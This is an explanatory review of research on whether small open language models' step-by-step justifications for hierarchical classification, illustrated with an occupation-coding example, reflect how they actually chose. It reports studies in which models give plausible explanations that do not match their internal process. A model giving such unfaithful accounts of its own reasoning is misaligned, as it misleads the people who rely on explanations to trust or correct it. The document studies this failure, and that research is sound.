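# Whether small open language models explain their choices faithfully when they eliminate options level by level

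## What the question asks, with a worked example

In research on language models, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents the process that produced an answer. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text before it. Most current models will also write out reasons for their answers, but they generate the reasons by the same process as the answers, and nothing in that process guarantees that the written reasons are the ones that determined the answer.

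Sometimes a model has to choose among hundreds of options that form a tree, with broad groups at the top, narrower groups below them and single options, called leaves, at the ends. One way to choose is hierarchical pruning, in which the model keeps one branch at the top level, discards the others with everything under them, and repeats this at each level until one leaf remains. A model can then write a justification with one step per level. The question is whether such a justification, from a small open model, describes what produced the answer. No known study tests all of this at once, so most of the evidence comes from separate tests of how models eliminate options, hold a hierarchy internally, settle on an answer, use their written steps and report what influenced them.

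### Small open models and their written reasoning

"Open" refers to a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes closed-weight models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's interface; open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download; and open-source models, whose developers also share the training data and code. Downloadable weights are enough here because they let a researcher read a model's internal states while it works, or alter those states and see whether the answer changes, neither of which is possible through an interface that returns only text.

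"Small" has no agreed cut-off. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a model into a mobile game, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters, while *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) treats 1 to 7 billion as the practical range for a single machine. Here it means roughly 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Memory is the main constraint on running such models at home. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that at 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take 1 GB for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 8.1 GB for Qwen3 4B and 16.1 GB for Llama 3.1 8B.

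New small open models keep arriving, and experiments lag behind them. Google's Gemma 4 12B came out in June 2026 and needs a laptop with at least 16 GB of memory, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*. On 4 December, merve and Yakefu (2026) introduced another on-device family in *Welcome Qwen 4*. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a November study of how models' answers affect their next ones, still uses Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

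Nineteen of the 22 models in that study are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers pretrained them on a large body of text and then trained them further to follow requests and answer in conversation. This is the kind of model people ask for reasons. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) observe in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that instruction-tuned models give very convincing explanations, often without being asked.

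A model's written reasons can influence its answer only if they come first. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The model computes the answer from input that includes these steps, so they can shape it, though they may not. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so at best it accurately reports how the model reached that answer.

It is an open question whether a model can give such a report. Madsen and colleagues note that the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so a model could in principle access or simulate its own earlier choice, but they also cite previous work that found models poor at this. They add that a model that imitates people well enough, both when it answers and when it explains, might give explanations that match its behaviour without having any self-knowledge.

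### An occupation to classify

The US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts jobs into a tree, and O\*NET, a government database of occupations, adds one more level. *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025) lists the resulting five levels as major groups with two-digit codes, minor groups with three digits, broad occupations with five, detailed occupations with six and specific occupations with eight. The 2019 version of O\*NET's tree has 1,016 specific occupations. The codes below follow the 2018 SOC, which is still current. The final structure of its successor is scheduled for 2027 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *2028 SOC Revision*).

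Suppose a model has to classify this invented job description:

> The successful candidate will clean and process large sets of customer data, write new functions in Python, build models that predict which customers will leave, design the yearly customer survey and present the results to management.

The duties follow the task list in O\*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists*, and the right code is 15-2051. Some of the duties would also fit other occupations. Designing surveys would suit a statistician just as well, and writing functions could pass for a programmer's job. The model has to keep major group 15 (computer and mathematical occupations) over groups such as 13 (business and financial operations), then minor group 15-2 (mathematical science) over 15-1 (computer), and then data scientists, 15-2051, over statisticians, 15-2041. Data scientists and statisticians are already separate at the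 level of broad occupations, but the broad occupation "data scientists" contains only one detailed occupation, so the example treats the broad and detailed levels as one.

A model might write the following. The text is invented, and no model produced it:

> Step 1: The work is analysing data and building models, so I keep group 15 and drop the other major groups. Step 2: The main task is modelling, not building or running computer systems, so I keep 15-2 and drop 15-1. Step 3: The job involves programming and large raw datasets, which suggests a data scientist rather than a statistician, so I keep 15-2051 and drop 15-2041. Answer: 15-2051.

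The example assumes that the prompt lists the candidate labels with their titles. Without that list, the task would mostly test memory. When Achananuparp and Lim gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an occupation's title and asked for its eight-digit code, the model got 7.7% right, and only 24.7% when they asked for the two-digit major group.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

The invented justification reads well and ends at the right code, but neither fact shows that it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that much of the later literature adopts. It calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing. To show the danger of confusing the two, the paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will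 reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Correctness is a separate matter, and it can apply to the answer or to the explanation. The answer 15-2051 is correct. The explanation can also be correct about the world. In this example, the SOC definition of data scientists does mention programming languages, and the definition of statisticians does not. Researchers who study hallucination check whether such statements are true of the world, but Madsen and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the explanation is true of the model.

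The combinations have different consequences. Suppose the model chose the right answer because of the word "data" in the advertisement, and the eliminations played no part. A reader who sees the right answer and sensible reasons will get a false idea of how the model will treat the next advertisement, perhaps one for a data-entry job. Now suppose the model answers "statistician" and explains that the survey work weighed most, and it did. The answer is wrong, but the explanation is faithful, so someone trying to fix the model can see what led to the error. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, the model may say it dropped 15-1 because the word "computer" never appears, which is a poor reason but may be the real one.

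In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) counted how often such combinations occur. They used questions with one intermediate step, such as the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, where the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. The models answered first and explained afterwards. An explanation counted as correct if it named the right intermediate person or thing. It counted as faithful if the researchers found whatever it named, right or wrong, when they decoded the model's internal states into words. The table gives the shares separately for right and wrong answers. It combines categories that differ only in what else the internal states contained.

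| Answer | Step named in the explanation | Faithful? | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 40.3% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Right | Right | No | 17.7% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 8.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Right | Wrong | No | 33.9% | 19.1% | 24.6% |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 41.6% | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| Wrong | Right | No | 14.4% | 14.5% | 7.1% |
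| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 16.0% | 14.1% | 8.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | 28.0% | 30.6% | 60.2% |

Gemma-2-2B's explanations were faithful for 57.6% of its wrong answers and 48.4% of its right ones. The other two models' explanations were faithful more often for right answers, by a wide margin for Mistral-7B. In all three models, 17% to 20% of right answers came with the textbook explanation, but the decoder found no trace of the step it named. The researchers call this pattern an "explainer parrot". Finding a step in the internal states does not prove that the model used it, and the decoder may miss a step that is there. Gemma-2-2B answered only 7.1% of the questions correctly, so its right answers are an unusual sample. The questions are also much simpler than the occupation tree, because they have one intermediate step and no branches to discard.

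Jacovi and Goldberg draw some rules for testing from their definition. People should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already understood the model's process would not need one. The test should not use the correct labels either, since wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones do. They would also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how faithful the explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find some input where it departs from the process. In the occupation example, this means finding the share of advertisements for which the written eliminations match the ones that took place, and the levels at which they match.

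Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption suits hierarchical choice poorly. One model could match the advertisement directly to "data scientist" while another pruned the tree level by level, and both might return the same code for every advertisement anyone tried. Final answers alone therefore cannot show which process a model used, so researchers have to alter the text or look inside the model.

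### Four ways the justification can fail

The model may have settled on its answer before it writes Step 1, with its internal states already favouring 15-2051 by the end of the advertisement. The written steps would then come too late to affect the answer, which makes them suspect. They could still be an accurate report if the model made the same eliminations internally before writing them down. If it instead jumped straight from the advertisement to the leaf, there were no eliminations to report.

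A step the model states may have had no effect on its answer. Suppose a researcher rewrites Step 2 so that it keeps 15-1 and drops 15-2, then lets the model continue from there. If the model still answers 15-2051, Step 2 probably had little effect. Researchers call a deliberate change like this an intervention, and they can also change an internal state or the weights instead of the text. Each test covers only the step that was changed, so Step 2 might have no effect even if Step 3 fully determines the answer.

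The model may also drop a branch for a hidden reason, one that the text leaves out. It might have rejected statisticians because "data scientists" came first in the list of options, or because an example earlier in the prompt had the same answer. Madsen and colleagues cite a hiring case from 2018, when Amazon found that its recommendation system counted "women's chess club membership" against applicants but "chess club membership" in their favour. A justification that mentioned only qualifications could have been entirely true and still have concealed this.

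The stated path may also fail to lead to the answer. The model might keep 15-2, reject statisticians, and then answer 15-2041, which is the code for statisticians, or a code under 15-1. This is easy to catch with SOC codes because the first digits of the answer identify the branches above it, and a short program can compare them with the stated steps. Of the four failures, only this one is visible in the text. The invented justification could have any of the other three and still read exactly the same.

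### Three set-ups

How easily these failures can occur depends on how the model is prompted. All four are possible when a single prompt asks for reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning steps may or may not affect the answer.

When a prompt asks for the answer first and then an explanation, the written steps cannot have affected the answer, so it makes no sense to test whether they did. The remaining question is whether the explanation is accurate, which means that it gives the real reasons for the answer and that its path ends at the code the model has already given.

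The remaining set-up makes a separate call to the model for each level. Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, used it to sort research abstracts and product reviews. A program prompts the model for a top-level label, then writes a new prompt that lists only the labels under the chosen one. For the job description, the first call would return 15, the second would offer 15-1 and 15-2, and the third would offer only the occupations under 15-2. Discarded branches stay discarded because later prompts omit them. Models sometimes answer with a label that is not on the list, and the program replaced any such answer with the listed label closest in spelling.

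With a separate call at each level, the path leads to the answer by construction and each choice affects what the model sees next, so separate calls are one possible remedy for unfaithful justifications. However, a mistake near the top carries down to every level below. Separate calls also don't make the reasons given within each call more reliable. A reason such as "15-2, because the main task is modelling" can still play no part in the choice, or omit what did. Yoshimura and Kashima do not test this, since they asked for no explanations, and their model, gpt-4o-mini, is closed.

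They also tried a single prompt that listed every complete path, such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease", and asked the model to return one. The model could have picked the leaf and copied out the rest of the line, even though the output looks like a record of moving down the tree level by level.

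## How well small models eliminate options and follow a hierarchy

Every level of hierarchical pruning is a small multiple-choice question. Each "drop" in the invented justification for the data scientist post implies that the model judged a branch to be wrong. This can only be accurate if the model is able to reject options and knows which occupations lie under the branches it rejects.

### Eliminating a single option

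A program can eliminate options using the scores a model gives them, without the model writing anything. *PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) does this, and is named after the "process of elimination" that students use in exams. The program labels the options with letters, takes the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score, and drops every option that scores below the average. It then replaces each dropped option with a mask, tells the model to ignore the masks, scores the options again and picks the remaining option with the highest score.

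Ma and Du tested this method on FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. Compared with scoring the options once, the method did better on five of eight reasoning tasks and came within three points on the other three. It raised accuracy on logical deduction from 39.8% to 53.6%. It scored 2 to 6 points lower on four other tasks that needed common sense or social knowledge.

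The best variant, which drops only the lowest-scoring option, kept the correct option in the first step 91.9% of the time, but its final answer was right only 68.7% of the time. Even dropping one of four options at random would keep the correct one 75% of the time.

Ma and Du write that the masks make their method "faithful and factual". This is true in a narrow sense, because the program prevents a dropped option from becoming the answer. But the mask doesn't show why the option scored low, and Ma and Du concede that the model still takes the masked options into account in its final choice.

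It is also unclear whether a model that gives an option a low score has rejected it. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) point out in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* that with two options, dropping the lower-scoring one is the same as choosing the higher-scoring one. They therefore asked models directly which of two options was wrong. The prompts contained ten worked examples, and the models answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the results for everyday-knowledge questions, where guessing would score 50%.

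| Model | Picks the right option | Picks the wrong option | Right option, with reasoning | Wrong option, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.6% | 32.0% | 86.2% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85.8% | 26.6% | 86.8% | 42.1% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 93.0% | 84.6% | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0% | 77.8% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

The two small models did much worse than guessing. When the prompt asked for the wrong option, LLaMA-2 13B named the right one almost three times out of four. Balepur and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many explanations of why an answer is correct and few of why one is incorrect.

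Some of the written reasoning stated a correct fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One question asked which biomolecule has no carbon-nitrogen bond and offered nucleic acid and carbohydrate as options. The model correctly wrote that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, but then eliminated "carbohydrate" as the incorrect answer.

Newer models still show this weakness, so it isn't limited to the LLaMA-2 models in this test, which are now old and had no instruction tuning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, tried both kinds of elimination on Gemma and Qwen2.5 models. Their scoring method first corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain letters regardless of the question, and deletes the rejected options instead of masking them. On arithmetic questions with seven options, this raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.3% for Qwen2.5-14B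 and from 60.2% to 64.0% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.

When the prompt asked for the incorrect option and the program removed one option at a time based on the answers, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell to 40.7%. On exam questions with ten options, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Neither model had instruction tuning, so a small instruction-tuned model might do better.

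Elimination needed the correction for letters. Without it, elimination lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the arithmetic questions from 74.2% to 65.1%, which suggests that the program was discarding some options because of their letters. The first cut never removes the model's highest-scoring option, because the highest score is always above the average. Elimination by scores therefore lets the model choose again from fewer options, but it cannot explain why the model preferred one option to begin with.

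*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) found that another superficial feature, the length of the options, influences vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had to match a photograph to one of four descriptions. In a test on birds with the species names included, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 76.1% of the time when all the descriptions were long, but 50.7% of the time when the correct one was short and the others long. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that their remedies, which included having models identify and discard the wrong descriptions, brought only partial improvements, and that none removed the bias well enough for practical use. A model that eliminates "statisticians" because the title is short is unlikely to give that as its reason.

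Models still readily write eliminations. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning that three models wrote when they saw only the answer options, without the question. One strategy was to discard inaccurate options, for example because spiders eat insects, not grass. A model can evidently write a sensible-looking rejection without seeing the question.

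### Whether models know the hierarchy

A model needs information about what a branch contains to drop it for a good reason. If the first prompt lists only the major groups, it doesn't show that data scientists belong to group 15, so the model has to get this from its training.

Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, tested 18 models' knowledge of ten hierarchies. They asked whether one category was a type of another, so guessing would give 50%. In the hard version, when the correct answer was no, the question named a close relative of the true parent. Llama-3-8B answered 88.0% correctly for eBay's product categories and 87.8% for a widely used set of diagnosis codes, but only 66.4% for topics in computer science and 60.8% for the family tree of languages. In most of the hierarchies, accuracy fell from the top towards the leaves. Asking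 the best models to think step by step made little difference.

The main exceptions were hierarchies in which a child's name resembles its parent's. A model can place the plant *Verbascum chaixii* in the genus *Verbascum* by matching the names, without any knowledge of botany. The same shortcut works for SOC codes, since 15-2051 begins with 15-2.

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested models on whole paths through the biological hierarchy. They found that vision-language models often recognise a species in a photograph but misplace it in the hierarchy. To find out whether vision or language caused the errors, they tested the language model from each open system on its own, with the species named in text. One question asks for the order of the black-footed albatross and offers four orders, three of them chosen because they are easy to confuse with the right one. Separate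 questions cover the family and the genus.

They scored the answers by hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA), which gives credit only for a complete path:

$$\mathrm{HCA}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_N}{N},\qquad c_i=m_{i1}\times m_{i2}\times\dots\times m_{iL}$$

Here *N* is the number of test items, *L* is the number of levels for an item and *c* is the item's score. Each *m* is 1 if the model chose the correct label at a given level of an item, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies these values, one mistake at any level makes the item's score zero.

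| Language model | Birds (4 levels) | Animals (6 levels) | Artefacts (up to 7 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LLaVA-OV-7B | 33.45% | 11.56% | 29.27% |
| From InternVL2.5-8B | 49.11% | 38.15% | 35.32% |
| From InternVL3-8B | 59.87% | 54.20% | 31.86% |
| From Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.86% | 52.08% | 35.06% |
| From Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.62% | 67.88% | 41.91% |
| From Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.98% | 83.08% | 41.19% |
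| GPT-4o (closed) | 98.81% | 96.85% | 42.31% |

The small models score far below the large ones on birds and animals. The best small model got more than a third of the bird paths wrong, although it was given the species and had only three levels to fill in. The artefact scores are weaker evidence about the models because, as Tan and colleagues note, the middle levels of that hierarchy are abstract and vague. Even GPT-4o scored only 42.31% on artefacts.

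Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 to see whether extra training with images had damaged these language models' knowledge, and found that the original text-only model did worse on all five hierarchies they compared. Better prompts did not solve the problem either. In another run on the birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model scored 66.26%, and adding up to five worked examples brought no improvement. With the complete bird hierarchy in the prompt it reached 74.82%, so about a quarter of the paths contained an error even though the correct ones were in the prompt. Listing all the SOC groups in a prompt may therefore help less than expected.

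Tan and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model encodes the plant hierarchy but cannot decode it well enough to answer correctly. They gave the model only a species name and trained a probe for each level of the hierarchy. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal states. In the deeper layers, the probes recovered the hierarchy almost perfectly, while the model's own answers reached an HCA of 64.21%.

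The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on 2,508 labelled species before being tested on 1,763 others, and both sets shared all the higher groups. The model had no such training for the task. The result shows that a wrong step in a written path is poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding distinction internally, but it does not show that the model uses this information when it chooses an answer.

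A model could also fail because it cannot use a hierarchy, even one it remembers. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests this ability separately from memory by using invented hierarchies. Each prompt describes a tree of concepts with names such as "wumpus", leaves out some facts, and lists observations that the missing facts would explain. The model has to supply those facts, for instance that all members of one group belong to another. When several were missing, most models dropped from over 80% correct on trees of height 1 to under 50% on trees of height 2, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Some answers reversed the hierarchy, which is like saying that all mammals are cats. Others ignored the upper levels and gave a separate rule for each small group when one rule for the parent group would have covered them all.

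All the models in the main experiment were large, with at least 27 billion parameters where the size is public. The task also differs from pruning, and the amount of text to read grows quickly with the height of the tree. Still, the result makes it unlikely that small models fail on birds only because they lack some knowledge of zoology.

Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, found that a model's answers at different levels of a hierarchy often disagree, which would not happen if the model read them all from one stable hierarchy. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out the full hierarchy for a photograph before answering a question about one level. For the same photograph, the model wrote different hierarchies depending on which level the question was about. The hierarchies were generally more accurate when the question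 was about a finer level, and Li and colleagues suspected that the fine-grained answer options were revealing the correct path through the hierarchy.

They tested this by removing the questions and options, so the model had to list a plant's hierarchy from the photograph alone. Among the lists that ended in the right species, 79.14% were correct at every level. When they gave the model the species name first, the figure rose to 99.52%. It was thus much easier for the model to list the hierarchy correctly when it already had the species than when it still had to identify it.

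### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of the three levels in the occupation example. If a mistake at one level doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the whole path is right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases. Over the five levels of O\*NET's tree, the figure falls to 59%. To get 90% of three-level paths right, the model would need to choose correctly about 96.5% of the time at each level.

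Pruning whole branches still takes far fewer decisions than removing single options. Eliminating O\*NET's 1,016 specific occupations one by one would take 1,015 decisions. Even a model with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of discarding the right occupation at each decision would lose it in 64% of cases. Accuracy also fell with each round when Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA-2 models eliminate the options of ordinary multiple-choice questions one at a time.

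Errors at different levels are often not independent, because some inputs are hard at every level. A vague advertisement, for example, may mislead the model about both the major group and the occupation. If accuracy is 90% at each of the three levels, the share of paths that are entirely right can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the same 10% of advertisements produce the errors at every level, and 70% if no advertisement produces more than one error.

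Tan and colleagues' results for photographs allow a rough check of whether errors at different levels are independent. On the four-level bird hierarchy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right label at 80.85% of the levels on average. If its errors were independent, it would get 42.7% of the paths fully right, and it got 43.76%. On the six-level plant hierarchy, it was right at 71.95% of the levels, which would give 13.9% of the paths, but it got 17.67%. Assuming independence therefore worked well for birds but underestimated the result for plants, where the errors tended to fall on the same photographs.

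In that test each level was a separate question, and a mistake about the order did not change the options for the family. In pruning with separate calls it does, and no choice after a wrong one can be right. The useful figure for each level is therefore the model's accuracy in the cases where all its earlier choices were correct. Multiplying these conditional accuracies gives the exact share of correct paths, with no assumption about independence:

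$$P(\text{all right})=P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)$$

The terms stand for being right at level 1, at level 2 given a right choice at level 1, and at level 3 given right choices at levels 1 and 2. A researcher can measure them by starting the model from the correct branch at each level.

### Right answers by the wrong path

When a model writes all its steps in one text, it can make a mistake near the top of the hierarchy and still name the right option at the bottom. The same can happen when it is asked about each level separately. In Tan and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 65.50% of the bird species correctly but got only 43.76% of the complete paths right, so about a third of its correct species came with at least one wrong group above them.

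In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained the model on plants to write out the hierarchy first, and it then began its lists with "Plantae", the plant kingdom, even when the photograph showed an animal. Its HCA on animals fell to 4.33%, but it still picked the right species 38.47% of the time, compared with 41.78% before the training. The species question offered only animals, so the model could hardly follow its own first step, but the result shows that a wrong first step may have little effect on the choice of species.

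In other tasks, models also give right answers with wrong reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) sorted several models' faulty outputs by type of error. In one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of a Gemma model's faulty outputs had the right final answer but wrong reasoning steps. Some gave the answer before any reasoning.

*The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on paths in small models. It tested eight models on knowledge graphs, networks of facts that link one person or thing to another. To find the mother of somebody's husband, for example, a model must move from the person to the husband and then to the mother. At each point a program lists the possible moves, the model chooses a move and whether to stop, and the program carries out the move. The model's answer is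 the person or thing where it stops.

This makes it possible to measure path fidelity separately from accuracy. Path edit distance is the number of moves inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's path into the reference path, so 0 is a perfect match. KINSHIP is a small graph of family relations with 101 test questions. MQUAKE-ST has over 38,000 entities, and the table uses its 1,504 single-answer questions. Every model received one solved example.

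| Model | KINSHIP: right answers | KINSHIP: edit distance | MQUAKE-ST: right answers | MQUAKE-ST: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 94.1% | 0.208 | 89.4% | 0.362 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.1% | 0.158 | 72.8% | 0.680 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 0.446 | 82.4% | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3% | 0.614 | 66.6% | 0.955 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 55.4% | 0.842 | 37.3% | 2.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 0.832 | 35.1% | 2.227 |
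| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 34.7% | 1.446 | 29.7% | 1.521 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 33.7% | 1.307 | 17.3% | 2.322 |

On KINSHIP, Ministral 3 gave the most right answers and Gemma 4 followed the reference paths most closely. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the two measures can favour different models. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the two models differed by only three questions and five edits, and Ministral 3 led on both measures on MQUAKE-ST. Phi-4 Mini seems a clearer case on MQUAKE-ST, with fewer right answers than Granite 3.3 but a much smaller edit distance. However, it tended to stop early, which may have reduced its edit distance because a short wrong path needs fewer edits than a long one.

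Two other results show more plainly that a right answer does not guarantee the expected path. As a baseline, Hernandez and colleagues used a program that knew the valid answers and took the shortest route to one of them. On MQUAKE-ST, its paths were on average 1.67 edits away from the reference paths, which had only about 2.5 moves. They also gave the three best models a more elaborate system that searched the graph and then let the model write its answer freely. With the narrowest search, Qwen3's path ended at a right answer in 54.7% of cases, but its written answer was right in 70.0%. Where only the written answer was right, a reader who took the path for its source would be mistaken.

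Unlike a graph, which often has several routes to the same place, a tree has exactly one path from the top to each leaf. If the model is called separately for each level, reaching the correct leaf means it took the correct path. The graph results therefore carry over only to justifications that the model writes in a single text.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the explanation to correct the model. Suppose the model keeps confusing data scientists with statisticians, and its written steps place the error in the choice between 15-1 and 15-2. A developer might add better definitions of the two groups to the prompt. If the model matched the advertisement directly to a job title without choosing between the groups, the new definitions may change the written steps but not the answers.

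A path that matches the reference doesn't prove faithfulness either. Hernandez and colleagues ask whether small models can "faithfully execute" a path, by which they mean that the moves match the path the question implies, not whatever produced the answer. In the graph experiment, the recorded moves did produce the answer, because the program carried them out one by one, but the record doesn't show why the model picked each move. It might have favoured whichever move was listed first.

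A written path lacks even that guarantee. Li and colleagues' model wrote an almost perfect hierarchy once it was given the species, so we should expect a flawless path even from a model that picked the leaf first and filled in the levels afterwards. With SOC codes, the model would not need to have learned the hierarchy, since it could read the branches from left to right in the digits of a code such as 15-2051.

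## When the answer is settled inside the model

The invented justification for the data scientist post describes the model settling on group 15, then 15-2, then the occupation. Internally, the model might settle on the occupation first and the groups afterwards, or on all three before it writes Step 1. Researchers have studied this order by reading models' internal states and by interrupting models partway through their reasoning.

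### What a probe can show

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. An internal state is this list for one token after one layer. To build a probe, a researcher collects states from many examples, labels each with a fact such as the job's major group, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the numbers. If the classifier also works on new examples, the states contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

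A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it finds. The probe might find "group 15" in the states at the end of the advertisement only because the text mentions Python, while the choice of code depends on something else. To find out, a researcher has to remove or change the information and check whether the answer changes. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

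Timing is harder still to establish. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that a model has not necessarily decided on an answer just because a probe can read it. A probe might read 15-2051 from the model's states halfway through Step 1, and the model might still end on another code. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes whether the model will be right from when its preference among the answers becomes stable. Faithfulness depends on the model's preference, even if that preference is wrong.

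### Traces of a tree in the internal states

Tan and colleagues used probes to read remembered facts about a species. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the shape of a tree that a model was working through. Each prompt contained a diagram of a binary tree, in which every node above the leaves has two children. The trees had three or seven nodes, named with random numbers. The model had to list, on its last line, the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third.

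The researchers took the internal states at the nodes in that last line and trained two probes on them. One looked for a direction in the states that tracks a node's depth in the tree. The other looked for a projection in which the distance between two states matches the number of links between the two nodes:

$$d(i,j)\approx\lVert Bx_i-Bx_j\rVert$$

Here *d* is the number of links between nodes *i* and *j*, the *x*'s are their internal states, and *B* is the matrix that the probe learns. The table shows each model's results at its best layer. The DeepSeek models were trained to reason at length before answering, and the Qwen1.5 models are ordinary chat models.

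| Model | Paths fully right | Mean squared error for distance | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

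An error of 0.40 means the distance probe was typically off by about 0.6 links, in trees where no two nodes are more than four links apart. For the chat models, it was off by more than one link. The depth probe's correlation with depth was modest in every model. The distance probe also carried over to trees with three or four levels below the root, but the depth probe's correlation on those trees was only 0.2 to 0.3.

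To test whether the model needs this information, Dawes and colleagues removed it. They combined the distance and depth directions into a six-dimensional subspace, deleted that part of the internal states at one layer, and had the model solve the problems again:

$$x'=x-P_Hx$$

The term subtracted from the state *x* is the part of *x* that lies in the subspace. They subtracted it only on problems that the model had originally solved. In the 14B DeepSeek model, this lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the six main directions of variation in the states across the whole chain of thought. This is a demanding comparison because those six directions account for much of the difference between states.

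The effect was less clear on other tasks. In one, the 14B DeepSeek model had to find the common ancestor of two nodes. By the reported percentages, deleting the subspace turned 16 of its 33 right answers wrong but also corrected 16 of its 49 wrong ones, so accuracy stayed the same. Deleting a random subspace made 9 right answers wrong and corrected 11 wrong ones. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace may contain other information the model needs.

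The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that some small models represent a tree while they write out a path through it. It does not show how they found the path, because the states come from the last line, after the models have finished reasoning. The prompt also contained the whole tree, whereas a model that classifies occupations may have to remember much of the hierarchy.

### Working backwards from the leaf

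Researchers have had to use much smaller models to get a full account of the order of computation. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained one from scratch on binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt gives the links between parents and children in random order, then names the root and one leaf. The model has to write the path from the root to the leaf. With six layers and 150,000 training examples, it got 99.9% of the paths right.

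They illustrate the method with five layers and one of their trees, in which the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Layer 1 copies the leaf, 9, to the last position in the prompt. Layer 2 finds the link that ends in 9 and stores the parent, 5, at the same position. Layer 3 finds 2, the parent of 5. Layer 4 finds 8, and layer 5 finds 4, the root. The model has worked out the whole path from bottom to top before it writes "4".

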